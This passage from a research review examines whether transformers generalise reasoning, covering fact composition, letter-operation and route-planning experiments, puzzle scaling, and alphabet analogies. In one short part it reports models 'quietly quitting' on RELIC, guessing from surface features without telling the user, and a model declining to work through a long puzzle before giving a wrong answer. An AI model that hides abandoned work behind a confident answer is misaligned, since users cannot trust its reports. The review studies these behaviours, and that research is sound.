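2. The last three layers combine Ben with "birthplace" and look up Lyon.

By the time the network has found Ben, the first five layers have already run and cannot run again, so it needs a second copy of the fact "Ben was born in Lyon" in the last three layers. Training creates that copy only if the fact was the second step of some training example. A fact that appeared only alone needs just one copy, in the early layers. On out-of-distribution questions, the network still found the right bridge entity by layer 5, but the later layers did not store the fact it needed next.

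Comparison avoids this problem because Carl's age does not depend on Ana's. The network looks up both ages at the same time in the first five layers and compares them in the last three. It therefore needs only one copy of each fact, and it stores the facts that appeared only on their own in training in the same layers as the others.

### The failure is in the second step

Wang and colleagues tested out-of-distribution reasoning with pairs of facts that had each appeared only alone in training, so their test could not show which fact caused the failure. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested the two positions separately. With enough training, the model could use a fact seen only alone as the first step of a chain, provided that the second fact had appeared in chains. Such a fact never worked as the second step. Composition therefore extends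 partly to facts seen only alone, which revises the original finding.

The difference arises because this kind of transformer processes text from left to right. Its hidden state after "Ana, spouse" is the same whether the question ends there or continues with "birthplace", so training on the single fact about Ana's spouse also trains the first half of any longer question that begins the same way. Training on the single fact about Ben's birthplace doesn't help with the second half in this way, because Ben is a word in the input there, but in the two-step question he is represented only by a hidden state.

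Ye and colleagues also removed some facts from the second position in every training chain while leaving them in the first. The network then failed whenever a question needed one of those facts in the second position. The partial success appeared when they kept 20% of the facts out of chains, but not when they kept out 50% or 70%.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, 2026) found the same asymmetry and examined what the later layers learn from single facts. The network has already found the answer to a one-step question by layer 5, and the remaining layers only have to turn it into an output token. A linear formula reproduced what these layers do almost perfectly for one-step questions but much less well for two-step ones. To test whether this explained the asymmetry, they trained only the later layers on the problem facts, presented as hidden states rather than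 words. This substantially improved answers to the two-step questions that the network had failed, although the extra training contained no two-step examples.

### Sharing weights across layers

If the network fails because its later layers lack facts stored in the early ones, giving both the same weights should help. Wang and colleagues made the last four layers of their network reuse the weights of the first four. After finding Ben, the network in effect runs its early layers again with Ben as the starting point, so it can use any fact stored there for the second step. Accuracy then rose on chains of facts that the network had seen only individually, though much later than in-distribution accuracy did.

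Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, confirmed this by running a four-layer block once, twice, four or eight times. With one run, the network failed on the out-of-distribution chains. With two runs it succeeded after about 7,000 passes through the data, and with four runs after about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does the same amount of computation as two runs, never succeeded, so the gain did not come from extra computation alone. In a separate experiment with longer chains, running the block more times at test time let the network solve chains longer than any it was trained on, but beyond a certain point more runs made its answers worse.

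Weight sharing helps a network compose facts that were present throughout its original training, but it helps much less with facts added afterwards, so it does not give the network a rule that it can apply to any fact. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught 2,000 new facts to weight-sharing networks that had already learned to compose. The networks could use a new fact as the first step almost at once. When a new fact was needed as the second step, they found the right bridge entity but still failed, unless they had another long period of training or many more examples of the new facts in chains.

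He and colleagues also produced a network whose accuracy rose late in training, as in grokking, but which did not go through the bridge entity. It scored well on the original test but did not learn to compose the new facts. Late improvement on a test therefore does not prove that a network has learned the intended steps.

### Changing the training data instead

A standard transformer can also succeed if its training data presents the facts at the right token positions. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) kept the architecture but added a second version of each individual fact to the training data, with a meaningless placeholder token in front. The placeholder shifts "Ben" and "birthplace" one position to the right, which puts "birthplace" in the same position as in a two-step question. The network never saw a chain containing the problem facts during training,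 yet its accuracy on such chains rose from near zero to 100%.

The placeholder alone did not achieve this. The network failed when only the problem facts had the new format, and it failed on every chain when the data contained no two-step examples. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the shared format connects the problem facts to facts the network can already chain. The complete success was with 200 entities. With 2,000, as in the original experiment, accuracy had not reached 100% when training ended.

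It is not clear how to do the same with ordinary text, where nobody controls the position of each fact. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real text by using biographies of 100,000 invented people, each of whom had a friend and an enemy. For some people, pre-training also included two-step statements, such as one giving the birthday of a person's friend. The researchers tried nine ways of adding these statements.

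| What pre-training added | Two-step accuracy, people who appeared in combinations | Two-step accuracy, people who appeared only alone |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step statements that name the friend | 2% | 2% |
| Two-step statements that leave the friend out | 54% | 1% |
| Both kinds, in sentences and in a database format | 76% | 1% |

In the best version, the model answered 82% of one-step questions correctly for people who had appeared only alone, so forgotten facts do not explain a two-step score of 1%. A network with a more modern, Llama-style architecture gave similar results. However, all the models were small, and the biographies, unlike much real text, did not mention related facts close together.

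Longer chains are harder still, and even the best version scored only 1% on three-step questions. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that models can learn such chains, but only with a great deal of training data. Karmim and colleagues add that the amount needed grows exponentially with the number of steps.

### Two-step questions in large language models

Testing a large model on two-step questions about the real world is difficult, because it may answer correctly without combining the two facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, which appears near her name in many texts, so a model could give it without using her birth year.

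Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on invented facts about spouses and birthplaces. The training data included 450 worked examples of combining such facts, and the test used 243 other couples whose facts the models had learned separately. Without a chain of thought, all four models did no better than chance.

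The same researchers then found that accuracy rose above chance when both facts had been in the same training document, when both were in the prompt, or when the second fact came from pre-training. To test the last condition, they taught Llama 3 8B facts such as an invented person's favourite programming language, then asked who created that language. Over 17 sets of such facts, the model answered about 20% of the two-step questions correctly. It knew nearly all the new facts and about 65% of those from pre-training, so it combined them much less often than it could have.

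This fits the pattern in the small transformers, because the new fact was always the first step and the older fact may well have appeared as a second step many times in pre-training. But Balesni and colleagues call the result surprising and do not settle on an explanation.

Another of their experiments counts against a simple version of the storage explanation. They trained Llama 3 8B to learn the first facts in its early layers and the second facts in later ones, the order a two-step question needs, but the model still failed on such questions. They argue that if storage order were the only problem, the model should answer about half of all questions correctly even without this training, because their facts would be in the right order by chance. They suspect that the form of the bridge entity matters too, since a hidden state suited to producing the word "Ben" may not be suited to looking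 up facts about Ben. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) also cites evidence that the final answer can become readable in a network's hidden states before the bridge entity does, which does not fit a strict step-by-step sequence.

Storage also does not explain failures on facts that are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test with seven short sentences: three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them, and a question. Most of the models tested did no better than guessing, which gives 33%, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of pre-training. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, but most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform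 Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, likewise found that language models tend to guess at random when the prompt contains distracting statements. They trained a three-layer transformer on a similar task, and it guessed for a long time before its accuracy abruptly reached 100%. Models therefore also need training in picking out the relevant facts.

These studies do not establish how well the frontier models of 2026 answer such questions without written steps.

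### What a chain of thought changes

A chain of thought removes the need for a second copy of each fact. Once a model has written "Ana's spouse is Ben", Ben's name is part of its input, and the next pass starts from the first layer, so the model can look up Ben's birthplace as a single fact. In the experiment by Balesni and colleagues, the models that scored at chance when answering directly were highly accurate on the same questions when they wrote out the steps.

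The storage explanation therefore applies mainly to reasoning that a model does not write down. It can explain why a model that knows two facts fails to connect them in an immediate answer, but not why models in Zhang's invented physical worlds wrote out the worlds' rules and still applied familiar physics. It also does not show whether a model can combine whole skills, such as two methods of solving equations, after reinforcement learning.

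Written steps also help only if the model can find the right ones. Wang and colleagues tested this with a harder comparison task, in which the model had to infer some people's missing ages from comparisons with others. Each question required finding two suitable people among an average of about 28,000 facts. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with all the facts in its prompt, scored 28.7% when it answered directly and 11.3% with a chain of thought, while guessing gives 33.3%. In about 70% of its chains of thought, it concluded that the question could not be decided.

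After very long training on the same facts, the small transformer scored 99.3% without writing out any intermediate steps. It had inferred most of the missing ages during training and stored them, so answering each question again meant comparing two values. The comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro is uneven because the small transformer was trained only on this task and Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024.

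## Letter transformations and shortest paths in models trained from scratch

A model that writes out its steps can look up one fact at a time, but it may only be copying the pattern of steps in its training examples rather than following a general rule. Two studies used artificial problems to test how far step-by-step solutions generalise, and their conclusions differ. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes chain-of-thought reasoning as "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a transformer could plan shortest routes on maps where it had never practised route planning, although it did much worse on routes longer than those in training. The results conflict less than the conclusions suggest, because the two experiments changed different things.

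### Two operations on strings of letters

Zhao and colleagues built an artificial world called DataAlchemy, in which every problem applies operations to a string of two to six letters. The main experiments use two operations. "Substitute" replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. "Move" takes the first letter and puts it at the end. A model receives a string and the names of the operations, and writes the intermediate string as its chain of thought before giving the answer. For the string APPLE, the four possible two-step problems look like this:

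| Operations | Intermediate string | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute, then move | NCCYR | CCYRN |
| Move, then substitute | PPLEA | CCYRN |
| Substitute twice | NCCYR | APPLE |
| Move twice | PPLEA | PLEAP |

The researchers trained transformers with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters from scratch. The models got every reasoning chain exactly right when tested on the same combinations of operations they were trained on, but only 0.01% of chains when trained on three of the four combinations and tested on the fourth.

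When the missing combination was "substitute twice", the models wrote the correct intermediate string every time but then almost always gave the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues explain that the models fell back on the most similar combination they knew. Given APPLE, for example, they would correctly write NCCYR, but then move the first letter to the end to get CCYRN instead of substituting again to get APPLE. In this training data, "move" always came second when "substitute" came first, so always moving after an initial substitution was a shortcut that never failed in training.

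The opposite error occurred in models trained only on "substitute, then move" and tested on "move, then substitute". Their answers were all correct even though their intermediate steps were all wrong. The order of these two operations does not affect the result, so the models could write the familiar steps and still reach the correct string. A test that scored only answers would have counted this as perfect generalisation.

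The models scored zero on other tests, which used an operation completely absent from training. This is weak evidence about reasoning, because a model trained from scratch on "substitute" alone has no way to learn what "move" means, just as a model that receives only the time cannot predict falls on Mars.

### Changes of length and format

Zhao and colleagues trained models on four-letter strings and tested them on strings of two to six letters. The models failed to give exact answers even for three or five letters. They tended to add or drop letters to keep their working the same length as in training. Because every training string had four letters, the data fit both "move the first letter to the end" and "move the first letter to fourth place" equally well.

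Similarly, models did well on problems with the same number of operations as some in their training data, and failed on other problems. When the researchers put more one-operation problems into a training set of fixed size, accuracy rose on one-operation problems and fell on two-operation problems.

To change the format, they inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the question. Accuracy fell as noise increased, and insertions lowered it the most. Noise in the letters or operation names hurt accuracy more than noise elsewhere in the prompt. Some of this loss is unavoidable, since nobody can answer a question that no longer names the operation.

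When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models that had failed on new combinations, about 0.015% of the missing problems (3 examples in 20,000) was generally enough for the models to generalise quickly. The researchers take this as a sign that models depend on having seen similar patterns, but it also counts against the idea that the models had only memorised answers. A few examples cannot show the result for every string, so the models must have reused most of what they had learned about the two operations and corrected how they combined them.

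They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B on DataAlchemy problems and saw similar trends, which extends the finding to larger models in a limited way. Before fine-tuning, both models answered at random, which suggests that the models couldn't use what they already knew about letters and ciphers on these problems. Asking the same models in plain English to shift each letter by 13 places would be a different test.

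### Shortest routes on unfamiliar maps

Tong and colleagues used grid maps in which some connections between neighbouring junctions are blocked. Each problem gives a start and an end, and the model has to write a shortest route as a series of moves north, east, south or west, without a chain of thought. If several routes are equally short, any of them counts as correct.

They trained an eight-layer transformer in two stages. They first pre-trained it to predict random walks on all the maps, including the test maps, so it could learn which junctions are connected. They then fine-tuned it on shortest routes from a single map with 2,000 junctions. The test maps shared no junctions with that map and had different sizes and patterns of connections.

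On routes no longer than those in training, the model found a shortest path on the new maps more than 90% of the time. The abstract of *Decomposing Extrapolative Problem Solving*, which appears to describe an earlier version of the same study, compares this to a person who learns to walk the shortest paths in New York and can do the same with a map of Paris. The comparison is slightly generous because pre-training had already included random walks through the new maps, so the model transferred the rule for choosing a route rather than the ability to learn an unfamiliar map.

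This is still a substantial result, because random walks do not show which route is shortest. The researchers made the walks much longer than any route in fine-tuning, to keep pre-training from interfering with the later task. The model had to combine the connections it had learned on one map with a rule it had been trained to apply only on another.

### Why longer routes fail

The model performed worse on routes longer than any in the fine-tuning data, both on the training map and on new ones. A simple explanation would be that longer routes give the model more chances to make a mistake. If it sometimes fails on short routes, it should fail more often on a route made of two short ones. Tong and colleagues call this hardness accumulation.

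To test it, they split each long route into two halves, both within the training length, and gave the model the halves as separate problems.

| | Routes of 21 to 30 moves | Routes of 31 to 40 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Whole route correct | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| A half correct on its own | 92.0% | 89.3% |
| Both halves correct | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole route correct, when both halves are | 81.1% | 58.9% |

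The share of routes where the model could solve both halves fell by only 5 points between the two groups. But among those routes, its success rate on the whole route fell by 22 points, from 81.1%. Had that rate not fallen, the model would have solved about 71% of the longest routes instead of 53%. Harder halves therefore don't explain most of the decline. Tong and colleagues attribute it to recursive instability, meaning that the model becomes less reliable as it applies the same rule more times in a row.

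The name describes the pattern but does not fully explain it. Giving the model each half separately also gave it a midpoint on a shortest path, which it has to reach on its own in the original problem. A start and an end that are far apart are also an unfamiliar input, even before the model makes a move. The experiment rules out harder halves as the main cause but does not show which of these difficulties is responsible.

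### What data, reinforcement learning and extra computation change

With a fixed number of training examples, developers can include more problems or more solutions to each problem. More problems worked better on new maps. With a small training set, the model reached 94% when each example was a different pair of start and end points with one good solution, and 82% when there were fewer pairs with 32 solutions each.

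Training on routes from about 16% of the training map gave an average of 94% on the three new maps, and adding hundreds of thousands more problems barely raised that average. Tong and colleagues report that covering more junctions helped more than adding new pairings of the same junctions.

However, training on more problems of the same length did not solve the model's difficulty with longer routes in this experiment. The training data had to include some routes somewhat longer than the others, whereas transfer to new maps did not require any shortest routes from those maps.

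They also trained models by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a valid shortest route and 0 for anything else. This made training more stable, but the models never exceeded the best result from supervised fine-tuning and made similar errors. How well reinforcement learning on short problems generalizes to longer ones also depends on what pre-training covered. Using more computation at test time helped models trained by either method, but did not overcome their failure on longer routes.

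The model wrote no working, so these results don't show whether a chain of thought would have helped. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* describes transformers that did write out their search for a shortest path. Models trained on long solutions with backtracking generalised better to new graphs than models trained on the most efficient solutions, even with the same total number of training tokens. Length alone does not explain the difference, because padding the solutions with arbitrary repetition did not help and sometimes made results worse.

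### Why the two verdicts differ

The most important difference is how much the training data varied. DataAlchemy has four ways to combine two operations, and the main test left one of them out of training, so a model could fit the training data perfectly by learning three fixed sequences. A map with 2,000 junctions has almost 4 million ordered pairs of start and end points. Storing every case separately would take far more capacity than a general rule, as with the small transformers that learned to combine facts.

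The route model's pre-training had also covered every junction on the test maps. DataAlchemy's hardest tests, by contrast, included a new operation that was never defined. It is fairer to compare transfer to new maps with transfer to the fourth combination missing from training, since the models had been trained on all the parts in both cases. The two studies' results on length largely agree, although the letter models failed completely and the route model lost accuracy more gradually.

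Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem in support of their view, but it does not settle which shifts cause failure. They measure the distance between P_train and P_test by total variation, Δ, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of examples. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no examples in common. With probability at least 1 − δ,

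R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

Here R_test is the expected error on the test distribution, R_train is the average error on the n training examples, and B is the largest error possible. The formula sets an upper limit on R_test but does not predict it. When Δ is 1, the limit is at least 2B, twice the largest possible error, so it rules nothing out.

Δ is 1 for a missing combination of operations, a string of an untrained length, and a map that shares no junctions with the training map. The theorem is therefore consistent with both complete failure on letters and success above 90% on maps. To predict which will occur, we need to know how the training and test problems are related, not only that they do not overlap.

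### How irrelevant context creates a shortcut

A third experiment suggests one reason long chains of thought fail. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of training the same six-layer transformer to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1). Only the last digit of each result is kept. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which is shortened to 6, and adding 1 gives 7.

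In ordinary chain of thought, the model writes all of these steps into one growing sequence and keeps everything it has written in context. A recursive model starts a new sequence for each subproblem, with only that subproblem in context. It solves the subproblem with the same weights and returns only the answer to the sequence for the larger problem. Both models learned from the same solved expressions and differed only in which part they had in context.

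Given enough data, both models were almost perfect on expressions like those in training. The researchers then tested them on expressions whose full working was longer than the training limit of 595 tokens.

| Length of working, as a multiple of the training limit | Ordinary chain of thought | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
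| 1.5 to 2 | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| 3 to 5 | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| More than 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

Guessing among ten possible last digits would be right around 10% of the time, so the accuracy of ordinary chain of thought had fallen almost to chance at twice the training length. The recursive model did well because a long calculation can consist of many short subproblems like those in training. Its accuracy declined at the longest lengths, where some subproblems were longer than any in training.

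### Why simplicity favours the wrong rule

Yang and colleagues explain this difference with the idea that learners prefer rules with short descriptions, known as a simplicity bias. Within the training distribution, this bias is helpful. Suppose a learned rule takes |f| bits to describe and fits all n training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new examples from the same distribution is at most

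(|f| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

For a 1,000-bit rule and 100,000 examples, the formula gives an error rate of at most 0.7% with 95% confidence. But it also applies to shortcuts, and it gives a stronger guarantee for shorter rules. The guarantee does not cover problems outside the training distribution.

A simple example in the paper shows how this can go wrong. The task is to recognise strings of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. If training covers all strings of up to four digits, only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that accepts just those two strings is correct on every training example and may be simpler than counting and comparing the digits, but it wrongly rejects 000111.

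A model that can see its whole chain of thought has many more shortcuts to choose from. In add(sub(double(6), 1), 1), for example, doubling 6 gives 12, which reduces to 2, subtracting 1 gives 1, and adding 1 gives 2. The final answer equals the result of the innermost step. If that were true throughout the training data, the model could copy the earlier result and skip the last addition. In add(sub(double(6), 1), 5), copying would still give 2, but the right answer is 6.

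The recursive model cannot use this shortcut. When it computes the final addition, its input includes the 1 returned by the subtraction but not the 2 inside the subtraction. To fit the training data, it has to use the numbers being added. If the same addition appears in a much longer expression, the model gives the same answer because its input is the same.

Yang and colleagues prove a related result. Suppose a model has learned a rule that reads the whole sequence, and this rule is shorter than any rule that reads only the subproblem and fits the training data. Then the model must get at least one training subproblem wrong when it appears alone. Otherwise, its rule would also work on subproblems without the surrounding text, which would make it one of the rules it was assumed to be shorter than.

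To check whether models take such shortcuts in practice, the researchers built six datasets in which some feature of the full sequence matched the answer during training but not in the test. In one, the training answer equalled a value from a deeply nested step. The ordinary model scored 7.0% on the test and gave the shortcut's answer 92.7% of the time, while the recursive model scored 87.3%. In another, the training answer depended on whether the final token fell at an odd or even position, and the ordinary model scored 9.7% on the test, compared with 99.7% for the recursive model. Across all six datasets, between 70% and 99% of the ordinary model's test answers matched the shortcut.

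These datasets show that a model will use a shortcut if one is available, but not how often such shortcuts occur in ordinary training data or whether the same ones caused the failures on long expressions. Isolating subproblems also requires someone to know where each one begins and ends and what information it needs. Brackets make this clear in an arithmetic expression, but in a legal case or a scientific argument, a detail that seems irrelevant to a subproblem may turn out to matter, and a model that isn't given it will get the answer wrong. The guarantee covers only subproblems that appeared in training, so new kinds remain just as difficult.

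### Puzzles that outgrow the answer

Researchers disagree about whether these results apply to large language models. The best-known argument began with *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models four puzzles that could be made larger step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to zero beyond some size. Near that point, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, even though the problems were getting harder. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not seem to help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current models may face fundamental barriers to reasoning that generalises.

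Its strongest argument is that a general method should not stop working when the problem gets bigger. The rules of the Tower of Hanoi are the same for 15 disks as for 5. A person who can state the method but makes the wrong moves has not shown that they can use it.

Critics replied that much of the collapse had simpler causes. A solution with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. The 15-disk list was too long for any tested model to write in the required format. One critic reran the test and found that, with 9 or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would object to the length, give the correct algorithm and then write a wrong answer without working through it. Another puzzle, ferrying pairs of people across a river in a boat that holds three, has no solution with six or more pairs, so every attempt at those sizes counted as a failure.

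All-or-nothing scoring also makes a gradual weakness look like a sudden collapse. Suppose a model has a 99.9% chance of making each move correctly, independently of the other moves and regardless of the number of disks. It would solve the puzzle 88% of the time with 7 disks, 36% with 10 and 0.03% with 13. Few people could write out the 1,023 moves for 10 disks without a mistake either. Most would write a short program if they could, and the tested models were able to write one.

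Some sceptics answer that a generally capable system should carry out a simple procedure as reliably as ordinary software. That standard is reasonable for a system that must work through thousands of steps unaided, but a model that fails to meet it may still have learned the rule. However, accumulated slips do not explain every failure on longer problems. When Tong and colleagues tested for them on their routes, they accounted for only a small part of the decline.

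### Large models on growing grammars

A later study, *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, July 2026), avoids the problem of long answers by asking models only for a yes or no on whether a set of grammar rules can produce a given string of symbols. For example, suppose S becomes A B, A becomes C D, B becomes E F, and C, D, E and F become t43, t51, t66 and t72 respectively. The rules can then produce "t43 t51 t66 t72" but not "t51 t43 t66 t72".

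The researchers generated 200 random grammars with up to 500 rules of each type, and strings of up to 50 symbols. The grammars are almost certainly absent from any training data, and each prompt fills only a small part of the models' context windows. OpenAI's o3 did best of the eight models, averaging 70.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4.1-mini scored 63.4%, o4-mini 59.2%, and the others between 48% and 54%. Most models did well on small grammars and short strings, but all of them approached or fell below chance as the grammars grew towards 500 rules.

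As strings got longer, the models wrote more text at first and then less. Their output peaked at around 10% of the limit, so they had not run out of space. Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the written reasoning of the three GPT-4.1 models. On short strings, these models often worked through the rules, but on longer ones they increasingly guessed from features such as string length. OpenAI does not publish the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, so the researchers infer the same change in those models from the fall in tokens. They call this "quiet quitting", since a user who sees only the final answer would not notice it.

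This is better evidence for the sceptics than the Tower of Hanoi, but it does not separate unfamiliarity from difficulty. A standard method for this problem takes a number of operations proportional to Gℓ³, where G is the number of rules and ℓ is the length of the string. Ignoring constant factors, 500 rules and 50 symbols would require about 62 million operations. A model cannot write out that much working, and the researchers predicted that beyond some size no model would do better than chance. Failure on the largest problems is therefore unsurprising. It is more telling that models stopped using a valid method when most of their token limit was unused.

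The study also does not measure how far the problems are from the models' training data. The grammars are new, but textbooks explain how to solve this kind of problem, and the researchers note that a model may succeed just by applying a known method to a new case. A model could fail because large grammars are rare in training, because keeping track of hundreds of rules is hard, or because training has taught it not to write very long answers.

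The tests of OpenAI's models took place in April and May 2025, and the Apple paper also used models from that period, so neither study can show whether the frontier models of 2026 still fail at the same sizes. Petty and colleagues found that models with higher scores on general reasoning tests could usually handle longer strings, so newer models probably get further, but they might still fail at larger sizes. Running the same test on new models, with larger grammars and a record of how much the models write, would help show whether they do.

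### What small experiments can prove

The strongest argument for small experiments is that they can separate causes that are hard to tell apart in large models. Researchers cannot remove every long problem from a commercial model's training data and retrain the model. In the small experiments, they could change the length while keeping the map the same, or hide part of the working while keeping the examples the same. The resulting explanations can be tested. For example, if irrelevant context causes some failures, hiding it should prevent them, and in the expression task it did.

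One argument against generalising from these small models is that, as with the orbit transformer, a narrow training set can create the weakness that the experiment then finds. Training a model on three combinations of two operations does little to make it learn a general rule for combining operations, whereas a large model has been trained on procedures of many kinds and lengths. Earlier claims about the limits of neural networks have proved too broad. In the late 1960s, Minsky and Papert showed that a single-layer network could not compute whether exactly one of two inputs is true. The proof was correct, but it did not apply to networks with more layers.

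There is also disagreement about what counts as reasoning. If reasoning means applying a rule without error to problems of any size, a single failure on a longer problem shows that a model isn't reasoning. But reasoning could also mean having methods that work on many new problems, though less reliably as the problems get harder. Such failures are compatible with this definition, and it is more useful to ask how quickly performance declines. People also rely on rules of thumb that work in familiar conditions but sometimes mislead them elsewhere.

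Small experiments can therefore prove that a kind of failure is possible and identify its cause in a given network, but their percentages are not estimates of how large models would perform. For example, the exact score of 0.01% on a missing combination depends on there being only four combinations. The relationship between training variety and transfer is more likely to hold in other settings, and researchers can test it in larger models by fine-tuning them on controlled data. To claim that language models in general cannot extend a rule, researchers would need either a proof that covers the models' actual architecture and use of tools, or evidence that the failures persist as models and training data improve.

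## Familiar problems with one rule changed

Outsiders cannot check what most large models were trained on, but they can take a type of problem that is certainly common in the training data, change one convention, and compare a model's scores on the two versions. The prompt states the new convention, and the structure of the solution stays the same. The score should drop only a little if the model has learned a general method, but a lot if it relies on answers and habits from the usual version.

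### Arithmetic in base 9

In an early example, *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and other models of 2023 on 11 tasks with a changed convention. Researchers often call such problems counterfactual tasks. One of the 11 was addition in unusual number bases. In base 9, a column carries over at nine instead of ten, so 47 + 35 is 83 rather than 82, because 7 + 5 makes one nine with three left over. The models had some success on the changed tasks, but consistently less than on the usual ones.

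A lower score does not prove that a model had only memorised the usual version. Most people who can add would also make more mistakes in base 9, because they have never practised it. To help separate lack of practice from a missing ability, researchers can give people the same changed problem, or test each skill it requires separately.

### Letter-string analogies

Researchers have applied both checks to letter-string analogies, puzzles that Douglas Hofstadter introduced in the 1980s. The solver sees one string of letters changed into another and has to change a new string in the same way. To change the convention, researchers shuffle the alphabet and print the new order in the prompt.

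| | Ordinary alphabet | Shuffled alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Order of letters | a b c d e f g h i j k l m n … | q m t b x e k a w r h n z d … |
| Example | a b c d changes to a b c e | q m t b changes to q m t x |
| Question | What does i j k l change to? | What does w r h n change to? |
| Answer | i j k m | w r h z |

In both versions, the last letter changes to the next one in the list. In the shuffled list, x follows b and z follows n. A solver who uses the ordinary alphabet by mistake will answer "w r h o". One who reads the example as an instruction to make the last letter x will answer "w r h x". That reading is possible, but people rarely choose it.

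In 2023, Webb and two colleagues reported that GPT-3 solved ordinary letter-string puzzles better than college students. Two other teams then shuffled the alphabet and found that GPT models did much worse, while people did as well as before.

### Children, adults and four models from 2024

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to children. The researchers tested 62 adults, 42 children aged 7 to 9 and four models from 2024. The puzzles used the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented alphabet of keyboard symbols. Each alphabet had five short puzzles built from the same few rules, such as moving to the next or previous letter or doubling a letter. People saw each alphabet before starting its puzzles, while the models received it with every puzzle. Each model took the test about 55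 times, with the letters shifted along the alphabet to vary the questions.

| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

The alphabet made no significant difference to the adults' or children's performance, but every model did significantly worse on Greek than on Latin, and worse still on symbols. GPT-4o beat the children by 23 percentage points on the Latin alphabet, which alone would have suggested that it reasoned better than they did, but it trailed them by 19 points on the symbols.

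Stevenson and colleagues tested each rule separately to find out which skill the models lacked. All the models could double a symbol, which does not require knowing the order of the list. They had trouble with the rules that depend on the order, particularly finding the previous symbol or skipping one.

A further experiment suggests that the models relied partly on an order learned in training. The researchers rearranged the symbols to follow Unicode, the standard numbering of characters in computers. In this smaller test, Claude 3.5 rose from 40% to 72% and Gemma 2 from 4% to 36%, while GPT-4o stayed at 60% and Llama 3.1 improved only slightly. The change would help a model whose training data often listed the symbols in Unicode order, but not a solver that reads the order from the prompt.

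The test also limited each answer to ten tokens, which left the models no room to write out any working. This made it harder in a way that has little to do with analogies. The scores therefore show only how well these models answered immediately, not how well they would have done with a chain of thought, let alone how well models trained to reason at length would do.

### Finding the rule or finding the position

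Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) had already offered a different explanation for the earlier failures on shuffled alphabets. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, they argue that the models failed because they could not count, even though they could find analogies. To solve a shuffled puzzle, they say, a model has to convert each letter into its position in the list, and language models are known to be bad at counting items.

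They tested this by giving the puzzles to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code.

| Version of GPT-4 | Result on shuffled alphabets |
|---|---|
| Answering directly | 21.7% correct |
| With a chain of thought | Better than answering directly, but worse than people |
| Able to run code, but told not to | 22.5% correct |
| Able to run code | About the same as people |

GPT-4 wrote the code without being told to and used it only to look up positions. It then worked out the rule and applied it to the numbers itself. In a separate test without code, it correctly identified how far apart two letters were only 10.8% of the time. Its mistakes on the puzzles also resembled people's. A valid but less abstract rule explained 38% of its errors, compared with 39% of human errors in an earlier study.

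The comparison of GPT-4 with and without code is good evidence that working out letters' positions was a major obstacle for it. But replacing letters with their positions also turns an unfamiliar order into a familiar one: 1, 2, 3. Webb and colleagues reply that people also solve new problems by relating them to something they know, and that GPT-4 chose the conversion itself. This is a fair defence of the whole system, including its code, but it does not show that the network can apply a rule directly to an unfamiliar order, as children seem to do.

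Nor does counting explain every model's results. To find the letter after n in a printed list, a solver can look for n and read the next letter, without knowing that n is twelfth. Stevenson and colleagues tested this skill by asking models to name the letters one or two places before or after a given letter. The results differed between models:

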